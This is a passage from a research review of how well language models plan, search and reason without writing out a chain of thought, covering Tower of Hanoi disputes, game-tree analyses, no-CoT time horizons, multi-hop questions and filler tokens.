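The difference between planning and execution was central to an argument about *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple. Its best-known test was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks. Reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small versions, but their accuracy collapsed at around eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked generalizable reasoning.

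In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) replied that the models were running into limits on the length of their output, or stopping early to avoid a long answer. When Lawsen asked for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Lawsen also pointed out that some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people cross a river under rules about who may be left with whom, and six or more pairs can't all cross in a boat that holds three people. According to The Decoder, Lawsen later said the paper was a joke filled with errors, but the objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases.

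The objection about output limits is much weaker. Lawsen estimated ten tokens per move, so eight disks need about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen acknowledged that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues added that with eight disks the first illegal or wrong move typically came at around move 40. Keeping the answer short might make a model stop at move 40, but it wouldn't make the model play a wrong move.

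Later experiments support this. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reran the puzzle with a limit of 30,000 tokens, and no answer was cut off, so the limit can't have been the main obstacle. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still struggled once the puzzle had about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, and often moved disks back and forth without making progress.

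So the failures were real, but we can learn little about planning from them. When Shojaee and colleagues put the solution method in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same point. If finding the method had been the obstacle, supplying it should have helped. The programs Lawsen collected also suggest that the models knew the method, although it is so famous that they could have memorized it.

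River Crossing is a better test of search, because many moves lead to dead ends. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro could get 100 pairs across in a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, where few sequences of moves work. Its success depended on how tightly the rules restricted the choice of moves, and hardly at all on the length of the solution.

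### Long tasks with a short view

A scaffold can make up for a model's poor execution almost completely. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a scaffold that solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It requests one move per call to the model and repeats each request until one answer leads every other by k votes, discarding responses that are badly formatted or otherwise suspicious.

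If each vote is right with probability p, there is only one competing wrong answer, and voting continues until one answer leads by k votes, the right answer wins with probability pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ). With p at 99%, a run of a million moves would almost certainly fail without voting. The chance of a perfect run is about 34% with a required lead of three votes and about 99% with a lead of four. The complete system carries out over a million dependent steps, but the model never has to plan beyond the next move in any single call.

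Voting fails when a model usually gets a particular step wrong. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle about swapping two rows of pieces, even though the prompt contained the best strategy. When the votes disagree, its scaffold has the model write out eight moves instead of one, so that a mistake may show up as a contradiction a few moves later. The effect of this change depended on the model and the size of the puzzle. With 15 pieces on each side, it raised GPT-5.2's success rate from 0% to 100%, but Qwen3-235B's only from 94% to 96%. With 14 pieces, GPT-5.2 stayed at 100% and Qwen3-235B fell from 100% to 84%.

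A separate planning step may not help if the model can already plan the task, or if it struggles with carrying out the plan. *Embo-Harness* (2026) tested recent GPT models on controlling a robot. An extra call that split each task into subtasks took more time and didn't improve performance.

### Classical planning problems

PlanBench, introduced in 2022 by Subbarao Kambhampati and other researchers, tests models on classical AI planning problems. In its Blocksworld tasks, the model has to rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. Early models did badly, and failed almost completely when random strings replaced the names of objects and actions. A commentary in Communications of the ACM credits Kambhampati with perhaps the first demonstration that a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, had the kind of trouble that Apple later described.

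Kambhampati and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models can't plan by themselves but can help with planning. In their proposal, a model suggests plans and an external program checks them, returning faulty ones with an explanation. Such a checker can greatly raise a system's score without improving the model's own planning. If a model's plan is valid 30% of the time, at least one of five independent attempts will be valid 83% of the time, and the checker can pick it out, so the system scores 83%.

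Other systems hand the search itself to a conventional planning program. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) describes agents that write the problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, so that such a program can solve it. On four sets of PlanBench tasks, this raised GPT-5 mini's average from 76.6% to 91.6%, whereas Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without it. These results are a real example of the comparison in the invented two-by-two table, though Gemini's small gain at least partly reflects a ceiling effect, because it had only about three points left to gain.

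Some models can now plan unaided. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 360 new problems in eight domains. Their Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, which made them much harder than PlanBench's, which have at most five. They also ran leading planning programs for up to half an hour per problem, and used a validation program to check every plan the models produced.

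| | Problems solved, of 360 | With names replaced by random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often recognized a familiar domain, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, even though random strings had replaced the names. Memory may therefore have helped in four of the eight domains. In the other four, which it never recognized, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

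Some valid plans were very long, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps, but a long plan doesn't require a deep search. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. That method works for any number of blocks and involves almost no looking ahead. Finding a short plan is harder because the solver has to work out which blocks it can leave where they are. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro's plans were consistently close to the shortest possible, even in a disguised version of the problem.

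A model can still write out a chain of thought without the scaffold. The length of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning grew in proportion to the plan's complexity, which suggests that it worked through these problems step by step in text. On the problems with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its entire reasoning budget of 65,536 tokens.

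## Search depth inferred from games

Psychologists can't see the moves a player considers and rejects, so they usually use the moves the player makes to infer how far the player looked ahead. They build simulated players that search to different depths, calculate how likely each one was to make the person's moves, and keep the depth that fits best. In the gem puzzles from *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving*, for example, each simulated planner listed the routes that would collect a set number of gems, took the shortest, and planned again from there. Planners with different depths often took different routes, so a person's route was evidence of that person's depth.

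When a language model reasons in writing, researchers can also read which moves it considered, but they still have to find out whether those moves affected its choice.

### What a single move reveals

The game four-in-a-row shows how the inference works. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board with four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a player can use any empty square.

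Suppose each player has placed two pieces and it's White's turn. White's pieces are on the second and third squares of the bottom row, and Black's are in the top right corner. A simulated player, playing White, gives a position 100 points if White has completed a line, and otherwise one point for each white piece on the two most central squares. If it looks one ply ahead, it finds no win and takes a central square. With a three-ply search, it plays the fourth square of the bottom row, which makes three in a row with an empty square at each end. Black can block only one end, so White wins at the other.

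| White's move | Points after one ply | Black's best reply | White's next move | Points after three plies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A central square | 1 | Takes the other central square | Anything | 1 |
| Fourth square, bottom row | 0 | Blocks one end | Completes the line at the other end | 100 |

People are less consistent than this, so researchers add randomness to the simulated player. Suppose it chooses a square it prefers 70% of the time and picks at random from the others 30% of the time. If it looks three plies ahead, it plays the fourth square 70% of the time. If it looks one ply ahead, it prefers the two central squares, and each of the 30 others gets a 1% chance. The fourth square is therefore 70 times as likely to be played by the three-ply player as by the one-ply player.

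But this conclusion depends on how the simulated player evaluates positions. If the player also gave 50 points for three in a row with both ends open, it would play the fourth square after looking just one ply ahead, and the move would not be evidence of deeper search. Researchers therefore have to estimate evaluation and depth together.

### Planning depth in people

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) inferred search depth from people's moves in four-in-a-row. Its simulated player scores a position with a weighted count of patterns, such as two or three pieces in a line that a player can still complete. It builds a search tree by repeatedly extending the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, passing the new scores back with the minimax rule, and dropping moves that score much worse than the best one. It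 also overlooks some patterns at random, to imitate lapses of attention. The researchers fitted the weights, the amount of search and the rate of lapses to each person's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line in the tree.

In games among 40 people, the fitted models predicted 41% of the moves that the researchers had held back. That is far better than guessing on a board with 36 squares. No model could predict every move of an inconsistent player, so *Using deep neural networks as a guide for modeling human planning* used neural networks to estimate the highest accuracy a model could reach.

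Another 30 people played for five sessions. Their planning depth rose by about a quarter of a ply per session, or one ply in all, and they overlooked fewer patterns. Their Elo ratings, which measure playing strength, rose by 90 points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention, and they found no improvement in how people evaluated positions. Depth also rose with practice among 1,000 users of a mobile app, although their evaluation of positions improved too.

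People tended to look at the squares that the fitted model searched, which supports the model with evidence other than their moves. Estimated depth also rose when people had more time per move, as expected if it measures how much they think, but the extra time didn't improve their play.

The estimates for individuals were between four and six plies, which is probably too high, since people reported looking less far ahead. The simulated player often keeps searching after it has settled on a move, and a version that stops sooner gives lower estimates. The estimates still increased with expertise under a range of stopping rules, so the method seems better at comparing people than at measuring anyone's depth in plies.

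Beginners may hardly search at all. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied people's first encounters with 121 board games, nearly all of them new to the players. A simulated player that looked one step ahead generally matched how people chose their moves. Games between such players also explained 81% of the variation in people's predictions of how a game would turn out, compared with 65% for players that searched about five plies deep and evaluated positions in a more sophisticated way.

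Researchers can also watch people search. In an experiment reported in *Adaptive search space pruning in complex strategic problems*, people tried out moves on a spare board before committing to one. They explored few moves, even on complex boards, and concentrated on winning sequences that their own last move had made possible. This saved effort but made them miss some of the opponent's winning moves. A language model's written search is more like these trial moves than like a depth inferred from choices.

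### Search trees in written reasoning

Chen and colleagues had 27 language models play four-in-a-row against one another, with each pair playing four games. They chose this game because models are less likely to have memorized it than chess or Go. Only 14 of the models returned their full reasoning. The others, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, returned summaries that left out intermediate steps.

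GPT-5 then converted 9,696 pieces of reasoning into trees. It recorded a move only if the model being studied had explicitly considered playing it or expected the opponent to play it. A simple program that looked for coordinates found 18.1 per piece of reasoning, whereas a person found 6.3 moves under consideration, because models also name squares when they describe the board. When the researchers checked 140 of GPT-5's trees by hand, the maximum depth was right in 98.6% of them and the whole tree was right in 75%. Most of the faulty trees were wrong by about one move.

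The average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78. A model at the low end lists moves it could play and writes almost nothing about the opponent's replies. Every model wrote more first moves than replies, and most wrote very little beyond the second ply.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models search less deeply than people, whose estimated depth in the same game is four to six plies. This comparison is shaky, as they partly acknowledge. The figure for models is a count of moves in a text, while the figure for people comes from a simulated player fitted to their choices. Counting the moves in a person's notes would probably also give a lower number. Beginners, who seem to look about one step ahead, might also be a fairer comparison for models that have seen little of the game.

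Models with larger search trees won more often. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote larger trees and won more games at high reasoning effort than at medium. The model was the same, so the extra reasoning must have helped, but it may have included more checking of the board as well as more search.

Breadth seems to matter more than depth for winning. Among models that considered the same number of first moves, those that looked further ahead didn't win detectably more often (p = 0.82), while breadth predicted winning after allowing for depth (p = 0.0025). But the models that searched more broadly also tended to search more deeply, and with only 14 models, this analysis could easily miss a moderate effect of depth.

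### Which branches affect the move

To find out whether the deeper branches influenced the models' choices, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for predicting a move from a written tree. The full-tree rule scores the positions at the ends of the branches and passes the scores back by minimax. The myopic rule scores only the position right after each first move and ignores everything the model wrote about later moves. A third rule mixes the two, so that a position's value is

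(1 − γ) × its own score + γ × the value passed back from later moves.

With γ at 0 this is the myopic rule, and with γ at 1 it is the full-tree rule.

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the other rule for all 13 models with enough data. In turns where only one of the two rules was right, the myopic rule was right 1,236 times and the other 512 times. The fitted γ was close to zero for every model. By contrast, Van Opheusden and colleagues found that a search model predicts people's moves better than a one-ply model does.

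These results depend somewhat on the scoring. When Chen and colleagues replaced the patterns with a more general set, the myopic rule still did better for every model, but γ rose to 0.23 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and to 0.21 and 0.44 for the two settings of GPT-OSS-120B. So the deeper branches may have somewhat influenced those models' choices.

The myopic rule also takes some account of the future, because it counts patterns such as three opposing pieces in a line with the fourth square empty. That pattern is dangerous only because the opponent can complete the line on the next move. Models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. A model might notice such a threat by writing out the opponent's reply, and the myopic rule would still predict the model's move correctly.

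Chen and colleagues also tested the influence of the text directly. They deleted paragraphs from the reasoning of three models and had each model choose again based on what remained. They always deleted the final decision so that the model couldn't copy it.

| What else the researchers deleted | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0–2.1% |
| All analysis of the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| All analysis of the rejected move with the largest branch | 0–1.2% |
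| Analysis of the chosen move, except paragraphs that consider only first moves | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, but also keeping paragraphs that consider only the opponent's replies | 2.1–3.7% |

Deleting the analysis of the chosen move changes many decisions. But nearly all of this effect disappears when the model can read the paragraphs about first moves, and restoring the replies as well makes very little further difference. This is good evidence that the models don't need the deeper text when they choose a move.

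This result is weaker evidence that the deeper text never mattered. A model may examine several replies and then write that its move looks strong. Because that verdict mentions only a first move, the deletion could leave it in place, even though it reflects the deeper search. A stricter test would delete the replies and have the model rewrite everything that came after them.

The table also shows that the models picked the same move in about 40–68% of turns even with every paragraph about that move removed, so their choice often didn't depend on the written analysis of it. They could still read their initial description of the board and its threats, which may have been enough. They may also have recognized a good move from training or worked something out internally, as a chess network can.

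### Newer models and the effect of training

Chen and colleagues tested models from 2025. Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models in *TsuGO*, using Go problems in which the player must find the move that saves or captures a group of stones. They also extracted trees from the models' written reasoning. They count the closing verdict on each line of play as an extra level, but the depths below leave it out. A problem counts as solved if the first move is right.

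| Problems | Average length of solution, in plies | Depth of Kimi-K2.5's written search | Solved by Kimi-K2.5 | Solved by Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2.8 | 3.8 | 28% | 65% |
| Medium | 6.6 | 4.3 | 11% | 21% |
| Hard | 11.9 | 3.9 | 4% | 19% |

Kimi-K2.5's written search stayed about four plies deep while the solutions grew from about three plies to twelve. People solving gem-collecting puzzles, by contrast, planned further ahead when the puzzle required it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's search depth can't be measured this way because Google provides only a summary of its reasoning, which may leave out replies the model considered.

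Looking further ahead helps little without good guidance about which moves to examine. A search program without this guidance built trees of thousands of positions and reached about the same depth as Kimi-K2.5, but solved at most 5% of the problems. KataGo, a Go program that uses a neural network to choose promising moves, solved 43–49% with a similar search budget. Bai and colleagues found that the stronger language models considered the right move earlier and spent more of their reasoning on it, and that these differences mattered more than the depth or width of the tree.

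Training can improve the moves a language model considers without making it search deeper. For *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on chess. The models wrote their reasoning as sequences of chess moves, so the researchers could read the search trees without using another model. Reinforcement learning made the models consider more alternatives and better moves, but the maximum depth of the trees stayed flat or fell slightly. Even after training, few of the written trees contained the first four plies of the correct solution.

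In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) found signs that models rely on learned patterns even in tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to search completely. They used reinforcement learning to train small models to write out their reasoning and then choose the best move. When they rotated or reflected a board, the models chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. A complete search would give corresponding moves the same value, although ties between equally good moves may explain some of the inconsistency.

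A model can also improve without learning to write search. Shen and colleagues trained some of their chess models only on the moves that solve each puzzle. Models of every size then solved a larger share of puzzles on the first attempt. Written search had an advantage when the larger models got 16 attempts at each puzzle, especially on the harder ones.

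## What models can answer without writing out their reasoning

Shen and colleagues' chess models that learned only from solutions had to choose moves without writing any reasoning. To impose the same limit on a large commercial model, researchers can switch off its reasoning, tell it to output only the answer and, where the provider allows it, start the response with "Answer:" so that the answer has to come next. They then give it harder and harder problems until it fails.

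A right answer may still come from memory or a shortcut, and even a model that worked everything out may not have planned anything.

### The no-CoT time horizon

The no-CoT time horizon is the time humans need for problems that a model solves half the time without a chain of thought (CoT). It resembles METR's time horizon for agents, except that the model has no tools and can't write out its reasoning.

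To estimate it, researchers need two facts about every problem: how long people take to solve it, and whether the model got it right. They then fit a logistic curve, which gives the model's chance of success on a problem that takes people time t:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here h is the horizon and s is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the model's chance of solving the problem is one half. With a horizon of four minutes and a steepness of 1, the model solves 80% of one-minute problems and 20% of sixteen-minute problems. With a steepness of ½, the fall from 80% to 20% would span a 256-fold range of times, and the horizon would be much harder to locate.

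In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 3.5 minutes on competition mathematics. About two thirds of the problems came from MATHCOUNTS, an American contest for middle school students, and most of the rest from Hungarian high school contests. Opus 4.5 estimated how long each problem would take a typical student who qualifies for the AIME, a selective American high school contest; nobody timed people on the problems. If every estimate is double the true time, every model's horizon is doubled too, but comparisons between models still hold. It would be worse if Opus 4.5 overestimated the times for problems that models find hard, because models' success would then seem more closely related to human solving time than it is.

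Greenblatt checked for memorized answers by comparing accuracy on easy and hard problems. On older contest problems that are easy to find online, Opus 4.5 answered 80–90% correctly without writing out its reasoning, regardless of difficulty. A model that was working the problems out would do worse on the hard ones. Greenblatt therefore replaced these problems with more obscure ones, on which accuracy fell smoothly as difficulty increased.

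The horizon then rose sharply with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives estimates by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On mathematics competition problems, the institute measured a horizon of 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. The institute had limited time for testing, and it warned that Astra's figure may be inflated because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

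### A curve that stops fitting

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* describes a broader attempt, with 37 tests in mathematics, puzzles, programming and other subjects. Six of the tests require longer output, such as a program, and a model could do some of its reasoning while writing it. The main estimate therefore uses the other 31, which have single-token answers.

Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the tests, so those tests can't show how long a problem must be before Astra fails half the time. The fitted curve was very flat, with a steepness of 0.276, which means that Astra's success rate would fall from 80% to 50% only if tasks took people about 150 times longer. The estimated horizon was 2.5 hours, but resampling the data gave a plausible range from 13 minutes to no upper limit.

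To get a usable number, they added ten imaginary tests, with tasks that would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail every one. This lowered the estimate to about 19 minutes, with a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Removing the tests on which Astra's success hardly varied gave about 9 minutes instead. The researchers' own guess is 15 to 40 minutes.

One reader objected that nobody knows whether Astra would score zero on tasks of two to four hours, and that a model whose success doesn't follow the curve has no well-defined horizon. The objection seems right, because with one imaginary test instead of ten, the middle estimate is over an hour and the upper limit is several days. The narrow range therefore comes mostly from the assumption.

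Results on a single kind of problem are steadier. Astra answered 77% of 897 competition problems correctly, and GPT-5.5 answered 39%. Astra's horizon on these problems alone was about 24 minutes (range 17 to 41), close to the institute's figure. Its success rate also varied enough with human solving time to give a usable curve, so Astra is unlikely to have memorized the whole set, although it could have remembered some of the answers.

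### Chains of facts

A multi-hop question requires several facts in sequence, where the model needs each fact to look up the next. "Which element's atomic number equals the number of US states?" has two hops: there are 50 states, and element 50 is tin. If the model has to answer immediately, it must find the 50 internally and then use it.

Shortcuts are a serious problem with such questions. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of naming the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" without knowing the year, because her name and that country often appear in the same documents. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

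Another precaution is to use made-up facts, which no document outside the experiment could link. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on such facts and found that they failed to combine two made-up facts but sometimes combined a made-up fact with a real one. The failures may therefore reflect how models store facts from a short burst of extra training more than their general ability to chain facts.

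Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, tested models on real facts, choosing questions so that always guessing the most common answer would succeed less than 5% of the time. Many questions combined facts in unlikely ways, such as asking who won a Nobel Prize in the year found by adding an element's atomic number to 1900. Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop questions, while the much older GPT-4 managed about 10% and 4%. No model did much better than chance with four hops. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, so Greenblatt marked an answer wrong if the response included any reasoning. There is a small chance that some reasoning went unreported and inflated the scores.

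Recalling the facts seems to be much of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put a table of the relevant facts for each hop in the prompt, and repeated the problem and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every three-hop question and over three quarters of the four-hop questions.

Questions are also easier when the model can recall the facts independently than when one lookup depends on another. Opus 4.5 gave the right total for 86% of questions that asked for the sum of two facts, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died. It got only 7% right when it had to name the element whose atomic number equaled such a sum. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. The two sets of questions differed slightly, since the harder set left out atomic numbers as starting facts, but the extra dependent lookup evidently made both models much less accurate.

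### One question, hop by hop

The no-CoT time horizon had doubled only about once a year before Astra. With Astra, it rose from about 3 minutes to 30, roughly three doublings in one release. Subramani suspected contamination and wrote new multi-hop questions to test for it. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered all 24 prompts at least 20 times, for 540 answers per model. OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any of these answers.

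The longest question in one series starts from Albert Einstein and ends with a chemical element:

1. Find the city where Einstein was born, which is Ulm.
2. Find the longest river that flows through Ulm, which is the Danube.
3. Find the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, which is Belgrade.
4. Find the inventor after whom Belgrade's airport is named.
5. Count the letters in the inventor's surname.
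6. Name the element with that atomic number.

Subramani doesn't post the answers on public forums, to keep them out of training data, but the last three steps work the same way for any city whose airport is named after a person. For Venice, they would give Marco Polo, the four letters in his surname, and beryllium, which is element 4.

The shorter questions in the series begin partway along the chain, so they share their remaining steps with the longer ones.

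| Question starts from | Steps to the answer | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Answers per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% | 20 |

The gap between starting from the Danube and starting from Ulm is only four answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. The drop from Ulm to Einstein's birthplace is too large to be chance. Astra can surely name the city where Einstein was born, so the drop probably comes from having to work out one more thing before the other steps.

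Extra hops don't always make a question harder, though. In another prompt, Astra had to name a famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to brew sake. It answered correctly every time, both with this wording and when the prompt described Japan's flag and referred to sake only as that country's national drink, which nominally adds two steps. Astra may go straight from the descriptions of the flag and the drink to rice, without first identifying Japan or sake.

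Subramani concludes that Astra can manage about four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol. These results rest on only two dozen questions, and asking the same question 50 times shows only how reliably a model answers that question. But the questions were new, so memorized answers probably don't explain Astra's lead.

A person who knew the facts could answer these questions in under two minutes, but Astra still got some of them wrong. Its 30.9-minute horizon on contest mathematics therefore doesn't apply to everything that takes a person half an hour.

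### Long calculations without facts

LatentMathBench, a set of randomly generated calculations, takes factual knowledge out of the picture. Each task gives the starting values of some variables and a list of updates, and the model has to output the final value of one variable. One task starts with a = 8, b = 9, c = 2 and d = 3, and its first four updates are:

- b = b − d, which makes b 6;
- d = a + 1, which makes d 9;
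- b = b − c, which makes b 4;
- c = d − b, which makes c 5.

The full task has twenty updates. Random generation rules out memorized answers, and adding updates raises the difficulty in small steps. The serial depth can be smaller than the number of updates. These four updates have a serial depth of only three, because the update to d doesn't need the new value of b and a model can do both at the same time.

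In the original version of the benchmark, Astra could handle about four times as many updates as GPT-5.6 Sol, and seven times as many as GPT-4, before its success rate fell to half. The benchmark's author then noticed that Astra could predict the results of some long, simple tasks with a single variable without carrying out all the steps.

This is possible partly because division in these tasks drops the remainder, so dividing any number from 15 to 19 by 5 gives 3. After a few such steps, many starting numbers lead to the same few small numbers, and a model can often guess the result from the last few lines. Multiplying by zero also makes all the earlier steps irrelevant to the result.

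The author therefore made two new versions. One only swaps the values of variables. The other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or (XOR), which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ. For example, 5 XOR 3 is 6, because 101 and 011 differ in the first two places. Given the result 6 and one of the numbers, 3, the other must be 5. None of these operations turns different values into the same one, so a mistake at any step carries through to the end unless a later mistake cancels it.

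Every model scored lower on the new versions, but Astra still led by roughly a factor of three. Shortcuts therefore can't explain most of its lead, which may be partly due to its architecture.

In principle, even the new tasks can be done partly in parallel. A solver can work out the combined effect of two neighboring swaps without knowing the values, then combine those pairs into fours, and so on, much like adding ten numbers in pairs. Sixteen swaps therefore need only four rounds. The tasks also require no planning, because they list every operation in order, as the words did in the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used.

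### Filler tokens and repeated problems

A model that can't write out its reasoning may still do better if it processes meaningless text before it answers. This text, known as filler tokens, can be a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. On Greenblatt's competition problems, counting to 300 raised Opus 4.5's score from 45% to 51%, and repeating the problem several times had the same effect. Dots and dummy Latin text worked about as well as numbers. Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions rose from 18% to 34%. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports that counting to 500 added about 12 points to Astra's 77% on competition mathematics.

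Filler tokens let a model carry out more operations in parallel. But unlike a written chain of thought, filler is the same whatever the model computes, so it can't carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. In an ordinary transformer, the longest possible chain of dependent steps is therefore the same with 300 filler tokens as with none. If a model does search internally, filler might let it compare more first moves, but it wouldn't raise the limit on how many moves ahead it could look.

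Repeating the problem may also help because it lets the model process the start of the problem with the end already in its context.

The best evidence about what happens during filler comes from Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*. They asked two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, questions such as "What is the sum of the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon?" They then translated the hidden states at the filler tokens into words and numbers, treating each layer as the last. The first atomic number tended to appear early in the filler and the second later, and their sum appeared in the final layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek got the total wrong, both numbers usually appeared without the sum.

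Brauer and colleagues also checked whether the models use this information. They took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the stored states at the filler tokens from one question's run into the other's. The answer to the question the states came from then typically rose from about 96th to 11th on the model's list of likely outputs, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

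One task was a small system of equations in which each value depends on the one before. Filler raised DeepSeek's score on it from 31% to 61%, which is surprising if filler only adds width. But the values appeared in the same order as without filler, from earlier layers to later ones, only spread over more tokens. When the model wrote out a chain of thought, each value appeared right before the model wrote it. So filler seems to help the model use its existing layers better, perhaps by letting it do each step more reliably.

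Some of the gains from filler have another cause. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 models and found gains of up to 13 percentage points, but the effect varied widely. All 17 kinds of filler helped the open model Qwen3-235B count the variables in a piece of code, but none helped it with nested arithmetic. In multiplication, the kinds that helped most when the prompt had no worked examples hurt performance when it had ten.

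Baherwani and colleagues then prevented the filler tokens from drawing on the question or anything else before them. In multiplication without worked examples, the gain remained, even though the model wasn't working on the problem at those tokens. The filler may have changed how the model distributed its attention or where it expected an answer. A higher score with filler is therefore not enough to show that a model used the extra tokens to compute, and evidence like the swapped states is also needed.

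It isn't clear which models benefit most, either. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports larger gains for smaller models, but in Greenblatt's tests more capable models generally made better use of filler. The gains are small compared with the differences between models. Repeating the problem multiplied the time horizon of capable models by about 1.3, while Astra's measured horizon is more than eight times Sol's.

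### Puzzles that call for search

Multi-hop questions and LatentMathBench tasks lay out the steps, so they test whether a model can follow many steps internally, but not whether it can choose them. Some of the 37 tests researchers gave Astra come closer to testing planning. In Sudoku and KenKen, the solver fills a grid with digits under rules about rows and columns, and hard puzzles may require trying a digit to see whether it leads to a contradiction. Psychologists study planning with the Tower of London, in which a person rearranges balls on pegs.

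| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's no-CoT time horizon (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes (17–41 minutes) |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes (1.3–1.7 minutes) |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes (50 seconds–2.1 minutes) |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds (14–23 seconds) |
| KenKen | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds (7–25 seconds) |

Astra beat GPT-5.5 on all of these, but its horizons on the puzzles are between 15 seconds and a minute and a half, far below its horizon on competition mathematics. This suggests that Astra is much better at calculating and recalling facts internally than at searching internally. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because people can take in a board or a set of pegs at a glance, while a model has to read a description of it. That would shorten the human times, and therefore the model's horizon.

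One of Subramani's prompts also requires a kind of search. It shows a coded phrase with its solution and asks the model to decode another phrase in the same cipher, so the model has to try possible rules and discard those that don't fit. Astra and Sol both failed all 20 times. But this is only one prompt, and they could just as easily have failed because models process text in pieces larger than letters and so have trouble with individual letters.

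Among the puzzles, Astra improved most over GPT-5.5 on chess. Players can find chess moves by recognizing patterns as well as by searching ahead, so the improvement could reflect better recognition, deeper search or both.

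## Path-finding puzzles with a known number of steps

In chess, a model can choose good moves by recognizing patterns instead of searching. To prevent this, some researchers use path-finding puzzles in which nothing near the starting point shows which first step is right. A model that picks that step more often than chance must have connected information from a known number of steps away.

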